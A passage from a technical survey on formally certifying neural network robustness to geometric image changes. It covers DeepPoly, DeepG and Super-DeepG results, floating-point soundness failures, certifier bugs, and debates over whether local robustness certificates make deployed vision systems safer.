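No value of ε makes the ball include every change that preserves an image's meaning and exclude every change that alters it. At ε = 0.4, the ball around a black-and-white digit excludes the same digit shifted by half a pixel, yet it can contain a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always places images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings is as hard as solving the classification task. Such a measure would make it possible to label any image by copying the label of its nearest known example.

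### DeepPoly's rotation of a single digit

A change can also be described by its own parameters. A rotation has one parameter, the angle, and a formula gives every pixel of the rotated image. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues used this approach to give what they believed was the first proof of robustness to rotations with interpolation. They proved that a network with 610 neurons still classifies one MNIST image of a 3 correctly after any pixel changes of up to ε = 0.001, followed by a rotation by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees.

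The method runs interval arithmetic on the rotation program to find a range for each pixel, and gives DeepPoly the box these ranges form. It can divide the angles into batches, each with its own box and its own DeepPoly run. It can also divide each batch into smaller intervals, compute a box for each, and take the smallest box that contains them all. This makes the batch's box tighter without adding DeepPoly runs.

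| Batches | Intervals per batch | Time to compute the boxes | Time for DeepPoly | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

Dividing a single batch into 10,000 intervals gives a fairly precise box, but the proof still fails. Over a range of 110 degrees, many pixels are black at some angles and white at others. The box lets each of these pixels vary independently, so it also contains blank images, smears and mixtures of strokes that no rotation produces. Intervals failed on the small example network for the same reason.

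With 220 batches, each box covers only half a degree. When interval arithmetic handled that half degree in one step, some pixel ranges were still too wide for the proof to succeed. Splitting each batch into 300 intervals narrowed them enough, and the whole proof took about eight minutes.

The proof covers one image, and an ε of 0.001 is only about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image. The method also becomes slow when a change has more parameters. Each DeepPoly run took about 1.5 seconds. If a second parameter, such as a horizontal shift, also needed 220 pieces, DeepPoly would have to check 48,400 boxes, which would take about 20 hours. With four such parameters, it would take more than a century.

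### Bounds that follow the angle

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which needs fewer pieces. DeepG gives each pixel a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the parameters of the change, instead of a constant range.

The paper illustrates this with one pixel of a digit that rotates by an angle φ between 0 and π/4. DeepG finds the lower bound in three steps:

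1. It computes the pixel's value at a few angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. It solves a linear program to find the line that stays at or below these points with the smallest average gap. The result is 1.07 − 0.9φ.
3. Between the sampled angles, this line may lie above the true value. DeepG uses a limit on how fast the pixel can change to bound the excess, here by 0.08 plus a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is valid at every angle in the range.

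DeepG then passes the bounds to DeepPoly. The bounds of all pixels refer to the same φ, so they preserve part of the connection between the pixels.

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with boxes on images that the network classified correctly. For MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, boxes proved none of the images robust and DeepG proved 77%. For CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 10 degrees either way, boxes proved 28.4% and DeepG 87.8%. As with L∞ balls, the rate depends on how the network was trained. The MNIST network was trained on shifted and attacked images. With ordinary training, DeepG's rate for the same shifts was 12%.

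Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, returned to boxes but computed them on graphics processors, which was fast enough to use many small pieces and to include the bounds in training. They could then certify whole test sets of 10,000 images, proving 94.2% of MNIST images robust to rotations of up to 30 degrees and 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images robust to rotations of up to 10 degrees.

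They also certified a network that predicts steering angles from camera images, for rotations of up to 2°. After certified training, its average worst-case error was provably at most 8.05°. For an ordinarily trained network, the proved range of steering angles was 180° wide, so it did not rule out any angle.

Batten and colleagues tightened the bounds by using several linear pieces per pixel, and decided up to 32% more cases than earlier methods. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) kept DeepG's single lines but replaced its iterative steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Their program, Super-DeepG, comes from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The table shows its results on networks from the DeepG paper, with 100 images per row.

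| Dataset | Change | Correct when unchanged | Proved | Seconds per image, DeepG | Seconds per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to 30° either way | 98 | 98 | 211 | 0.40 |
| MNIST | shift up to 1 pixel in each direction | 99 | 98 | 461 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° either way | 74 | 65 | 2,390 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | scaling up to 1% either way | 79 | 75 | 248 | 0.20 |
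| CIFAR-10 | shearing up to 2% either way | 72 | 69 | 278 | 0.18 |

DeepG ran on a CPU, so hardware accounts for part of the speed-up. It proved as many images robust as Super-DeepG in every row except scaling, where it proved 69. The MNIST shifts include the one-pixel shift that no useful L∞ ball can cover, and Super-DeepG proves 98 of the 99 correctly classified digits robust to it.

Results are much weaker on TinyImageNet, a dataset of more varied photographs. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, Super-DeepG proved 18 of 100 images robust on a network without special geometric training. Yang and colleagues had proved 17.4% of the full test set robust on a network trained for the purpose, which classified 32.2% of the unrotated images correctly. Combined changes are also difficult to certify. Yang and colleagues allowed CIFAR-10 images to vary by 1% in scale, 1 degree in angle and 1% in contrast,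 with a tiny change in brightness, and proved 42.3% of them robust. The network classified 71.3% of the unchanged images correctly.

These proofs cover rotation as the formula defines it. Yang and colleagues fill the empty corners of a rotated image with black by default, as DeepG does. A tilted camera would record more of the scene in those corners.

### Changes that are hard to write down

When a camera moves, near objects shift more than distant ones and uncover things the original image does not show, so no formula can compute the new image from the original alone. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) call robustness to camera motion an open problem and solve it for mostly flat scenes, such as traffic signs, road markings and runways. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a formula that gives each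 pixel's new position as a ratio of two linear expressions. The ratio captures perspective, which rotation, scaling and shearing within the image cannot reproduce. The method assumes the lens distortion is known and nothing blocks the surface from view.

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, also start from the camera's position and enclose all the images that the camera could take when its position and angle are uncertain. The method works only for a target whose geometry is known, at least within stated limits, such as standardized runway markings. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) instead covers separate geometric changes to several objects in one image.

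Changes in weather are harder to cover than rotation, because no short formula gives all the ways a street could look in snow, whereas the angle determines every pixel of a rotated picture. Durand and colleagues name snow and lens flare as examples of more complex changes. A simulator could generate snowy images from a few parameters, but a proof would then cover only the snow that the simulator can produce.

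A simple but crude way to describe a new object in the scene is to let the pixels in one area take any value. The resulting set of inputs covers every object that could appear in that area, but also every other pattern, including ones designed to fool the network. Each possible position and size of the object needs its own set.

The developers can reply that these methods are not limited to the L∞ ball. Singh and colleagues present DeepPoly as a building block for proving complex specifications, with rotation as their example. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that DeepPoly accepts input regions described by linear constraints on the pixels. Such constraints are easy to write for L∞ balls and for patches that cover part of an image. Rotated images do not form such a region, but DeepG computes linear bounds that enclose them tightly enough to be useful.

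This is a good answer to the criticism that the certifiers can only handle noise. But someone still has to choose the constraints that define the region, and a certifier cannot check that choice. If the region omits half the images that a camera will record, the proof is still sound for the other half but doesn't cover the omitted images.

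## Whether certified local robustness makes a system safer

Müller and colleagues, Püschel among them, open the PRIMA paper with the statement that formal verification is critical if people are to adopt neural networks safely in the real world. A certificate by itself shows only that a label stays the same throughout a region. Anyone who concludes from it that a system is safer in use also assumes four things:

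1. The proof holds for the network as it runs on actual hardware.
2. The label that stays the same is the right label.
3. Proofs about test images carry over to the inputs the system meets in use.
4. The failures that matter come from small changes to an input.

Rounding errors on real hardware seem to be a small worry for a network from a trusted source. It is harder to know whether the label is right and whether the inputs and failures that occur in use resemble those the proof covers, and a certifier cannot check either.

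### Rounding in the certifier and in the network

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding can therefore make the certifier's bounds slightly too tight and shift the network's scores from their exact values.

DeepZ and DeepPoly round their bounds outwards so that the bounds contain the exact value despite floating-point errors. In its documentation of *ERAN*, ETH Zurich's SRI Lab describes the program as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the external solver used in two modes, RefineZono and RefinePoly. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced RefineZono, which adds linear and mixed-integer programming to DeepZ. RefinePoly does the same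 for DeepPoly and includes k-ReLU and PRIMA, which both pass their joint constraints to the solver. The exception therefore applies to k-ReLU and PRIMA, but not to images that PRIMA certifies with DeepPoly alone before calling the solver.

Solver errors can produce false proofs. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network to exploit these errors, with a hidden fault that makes every certificate for it false. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity ran several certifiers on this network. DeepZ and DeepPoly rightly certified none of the test images, but RefinePoly issued false certificates.

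Szász and colleagues mainly argue that outward rounding is not enough, because it only ensures that the bounds contain the exact value, and the deployed network computes a different one. Their clearest example is a neuron that adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. Adding these from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic gives 512. If 2⁵³ comes first, each 1 added to it is lost to rounding, and the result is 0. A certifier that adds from left to right gets exactly 512, so its bounds need not include 0. The order of addition in a deployed network depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together.

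They hid neurons of this kind in an MNIST network, wired so that an unexpected result makes the network misclassify almost everything. In an environment that produced such a result, the network's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. They tried different precisions and eight combinations of library, processor and batch size, then checked whether any of 100 images were still certified as robust.

| What sets off the hidden fault | Set off in a tested environment? | DeepZ and DeepPoly | RefinePoly | β-CROWN, 64-bit |
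|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic | yes | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| Order of addition, easy case | yes | not fooled | not fooled | not fooled |
| Order of addition, harder case | yes | not fooled | not fooled | fooled |
| Order of addition, 512 ones | no | fooled | fooled | fooled |

Szász and colleagues attribute the ETH methods' success in the harder case to luck, perhaps because their bounds happened to be wider. They also prove that simple interval bounds are sound if the environment is deterministic and the certifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations. So a developer can make this premise hold by fixing the environment, but the certificate is then valid only in that environment.

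The attack also requires someone to tamper with the weights. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined how much this requirement matters, using a different kind of certifier, based on a Lipschitz constant. The constant limits how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input changes. If the gap at an image is larger than the constant times ε, no change of size ε can close it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) had formally verified the certifier's code in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*. Murray searched among ordinary 8-bit images for false certificates on three normally trained networks and found none at the usual radii.

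Murray then added a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates became false. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network made at least 7.9% of its certificates false. Although these results do not transfer directly to DeepPoly, they suggest that rounding is mainly a danger for people who certify a network they downloaded from a stranger.

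Murray counts DeepZ and DeepPoly among the certifiers whose guarantees cover a network's floating-point execution under standard rounding rules. Szász and colleagues dispute this where the order of operations is unknown. Even under standard rules, accounting for rounding can greatly reduce certified accuracy. GPUPoly lost no proofs this way with 64-bit arithmetic, but in its 32-bit mode, its certified accuracy fell from 97.1% to 90.5% on an MNIST network, from 41.3% to 0.02% on a CIFAR-10 network, and to almost nothing on three others. These networks had been trained to suit Lipschitz certifiers, which may have worsened GPUPoly's results. For 16-bit arithmetic, neither Murray's method nor an adapted GPUPoly proved anything.

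One could instead translate the network into C and verify the program itself. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the most successful of eight general program verifiers solved 375 of 912 problems in its best configuration, but gave wrong answers on 69.

### Bugs and borderline counterexamples

A certifier can have bugs even when the theorem behind it is correct. While developing their verified certifier, Tobler and colleagues found bugs in an earlier one by Klas Leino and colleagues. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The earlier certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the test images it had certified as robust.

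Such errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most verification problems. VNN-COMP accepts a proof unless another entrant finds a valid counterexample. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a "counterexample" to it could both count as correct. Under a change Ladner and colleagues made in 2026, the input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organizers run it through the network in a fixed software environment. If the output misses its limits by no more than 10⁻⁴, the entrant keeps full points but cannot overturn anyone else's proof. The organizers acknowledge that their reference run is subject to rounding, so borderline cases may still come out differently elsewhere.

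In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) instead construct problems whose answers they know in advance. These tests exposed several numerical tolerance problems and a bug in popular verifiers.

### Robust but wrong

A network that labels every image "3" is perfectly robust. A sound and precise certifier would certify it for any image and any ε, even though the network would misclassify roughly nine digits in ten. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, use a constant classifier to illustrate that a certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is correct. Researchers can exclude misclassified test images because they have the true labels. In use, there is no true label to compare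 with, and an image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate.

Much of their case concerns randomized smoothing, a probabilistic method that adds random noise to an image many times and takes the most frequent label. If that label appears with probability at least p and the runner-up with probability at most q, the label is stable within a Euclidean distance of

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

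where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In Cullen and colleagues' example, p is 0.75 for every possible input. So q is at most 0.25, and every input gets a radius of at least 0.67σ, however poor the classifier is.

The point about wrong labels applies equally to DeepZ and its successors. Their warning that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search applies more to smoothing, because smoothing computes a radius for each input, while the ETH certifiers normally give a yes or no for one chosen ε.

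*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) responds to the concern about altered images. Suppose an attacker changes a clean image by at most ε, and the system certifies the altered image with the same ε before acting on it. The clean image then lies inside the certified ball, so the network gives both images the same label. That label may be wrong, but the network would have made the same error without the attack.

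Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate keeps the prediction constant against an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε, but they doubt that a defender can know the attacker's limit. An attacker who can change pixels by 2ε might reach an image for which the network gives the same wrong label throughout the ε-ball. A sound certifier could correctly certify that image as robust.

Mangal and colleagues' defence also requires a certifier that runs on every input as it arrives, and a fallback, such as a human reviewer, for inputs without a proof. PRIMA is poorly suited to this because even on the smallest MNIST network it would take more than two minutes per image and reject nearly half of the correctly classified digits. An attacker could also make the system less useful by sending inputs designed to fail the check.

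For such reasons, Mangal and colleagues consider certification useful mainly when it shapes training, not as an end in itself for finished networks. They favour Lipschitz methods because the check is fast. In Murray's tests, the check took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Mangal and colleagues also cite Leino's theorem that if images with different labels are always at least 2ε apart, some function classifies all of them correctly, is robust at all of them and passes a simple Lipschitz check. Accuracy and certifiability therefore need not conflict in principle, but the theorem doesn't show how to train such a network. Murray's CIFAR-10 network, trained with the Lipschitz approach, classifies only 57.7% of images correctly.

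### From test images to new inputs

Each certificate covers only the ball around one image, but Mangal and colleagues prove that the share of certified test images is informative about new images under two assumptions: new images come from the same source as the test images, and no change of up to ε alters an image's true label. The network's accuracy under any attack within ε is then at least its certified accuracy, because a new image that is correctly labeled and certified stays correctly labeled under every such attack.

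The test set gives only an estimate of the certified accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from n random test images is too high by more than √(ln 20 / 2n) at most 5% of the time. PRIMA certified 510 of 1,000 test digits on the smallest MNIST network, and the margin for 1,000 images is 3.9 percentage points. One can therefore be 95% confident that the network labels at least 47% of new digits correctly under every attack with ε = 0.026, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing with known attacks can't support this claim, because someone may later find a better attack. Mangal and colleagues argue for certification largely because it avoids the cycle of attacks and patches.

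Both assumptions can fail. Tramèr and colleagues had people relabel altered MNIST digits and found that changes of 0.3 or 0.4 sometimes alter the true label. The images from a deployed camera rarely come from the same source as those in a benchmark. Cullen and colleagues point out that the standard datasets lack diversity, which limits how far results on them transfer to other data.

Certifying each input as it arrives removes the need for a representative test set, but it does not help with unfamiliar inputs. A network trained without images of snow-covered roads may misclassify one by a wide margin, and a certifier would then prove that faint noise does not change the wrong classification.

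### Which failures matter

Müller and colleagues present PRIMA as a step towards verifying real-world applications such as autonomous driving. Their evidence is the experiment with the steering-angle network. The proof does not include the car's speed, the road or how later steering corrects an error, all of which also affect whether the car stays in its lane.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues questioned the relevance of small perturbations. As Mangal and colleagues summarize this line of criticism, the attacker usually assumed is too weak, because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and also too strong, because few of them can adjust every pixel that reaches the network. This fits the physical attacks that Mangal and colleagues list, in which researchers fooled face recognition with printed eyeglasses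 and T-shirts, and used patches on a stop sign to make a vision system read it as a speed limit. These attacks make large changes to part of a scene, so an L∞ certificate with a small ε does not cover them.

Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. A network that changes its answer because of invisible noise is relying on features that no person would use, which is a defect even if nobody exploits it. They add that nobody can define "looks the same to a person" precisely enough to prove anything about it. This is a good argument for fixing the defect, but a weaker one for thinking that a network without it is safe, because a network can meet a minimum requirement and still fail in other ways.

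The most direct link Mangal and colleagues offer between local robustness and the safety of a whole system comes from research on machines that steer by camera. More accurate vision networks allowed stronger safety proofs for the complete system, and networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. If this correlation holds in use, a certificate could indicate that a prediction deserves more trust. But Mangal and colleagues also say that the practical impact of robustness research is unclear and that certified defences are not widely adopted.

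Cullen and colleagues agree in principle that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make people neglect other precautions, so that certificates become "security theatre". They argue for this prediction partly by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies can use as advertising. The prediction would be wrong if users understood what a certificate covers.

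### Standards and proofs about whole systems

Organizations that manage AI risk could use a robustness certificate within existing frameworks. Cullen and colleagues mention ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. Both call for continuous monitoring of many risks, so a robustness proof could supply only one piece of evidence. A more specific standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), describes how to use formal methods to assess neural network robustness.

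*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in 2024 by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, makes the much more ambitious proposal that developers prove an AI system meets a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world in which it acts. Gilmer, Mangal and Cullen and their colleagues discuss small perturbations directly, while Dalrymple and colleagues are concerned with the effects of whole systems. For that purpose, an unchanged label would be a very limited specification, and a ball of pixel values would be a very limited model of the world.

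Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and models, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to get strong guarantees about it. This objection is weaker against a narrow claim such as "no change of 2/255 alters this label", which needs hardly any model of the world, than against a broad one such as "this car will stop for pedestrians". Proofs about standardized runway markings fall in between, because engineers can measure the markings and the camera and state how far either may deviate.
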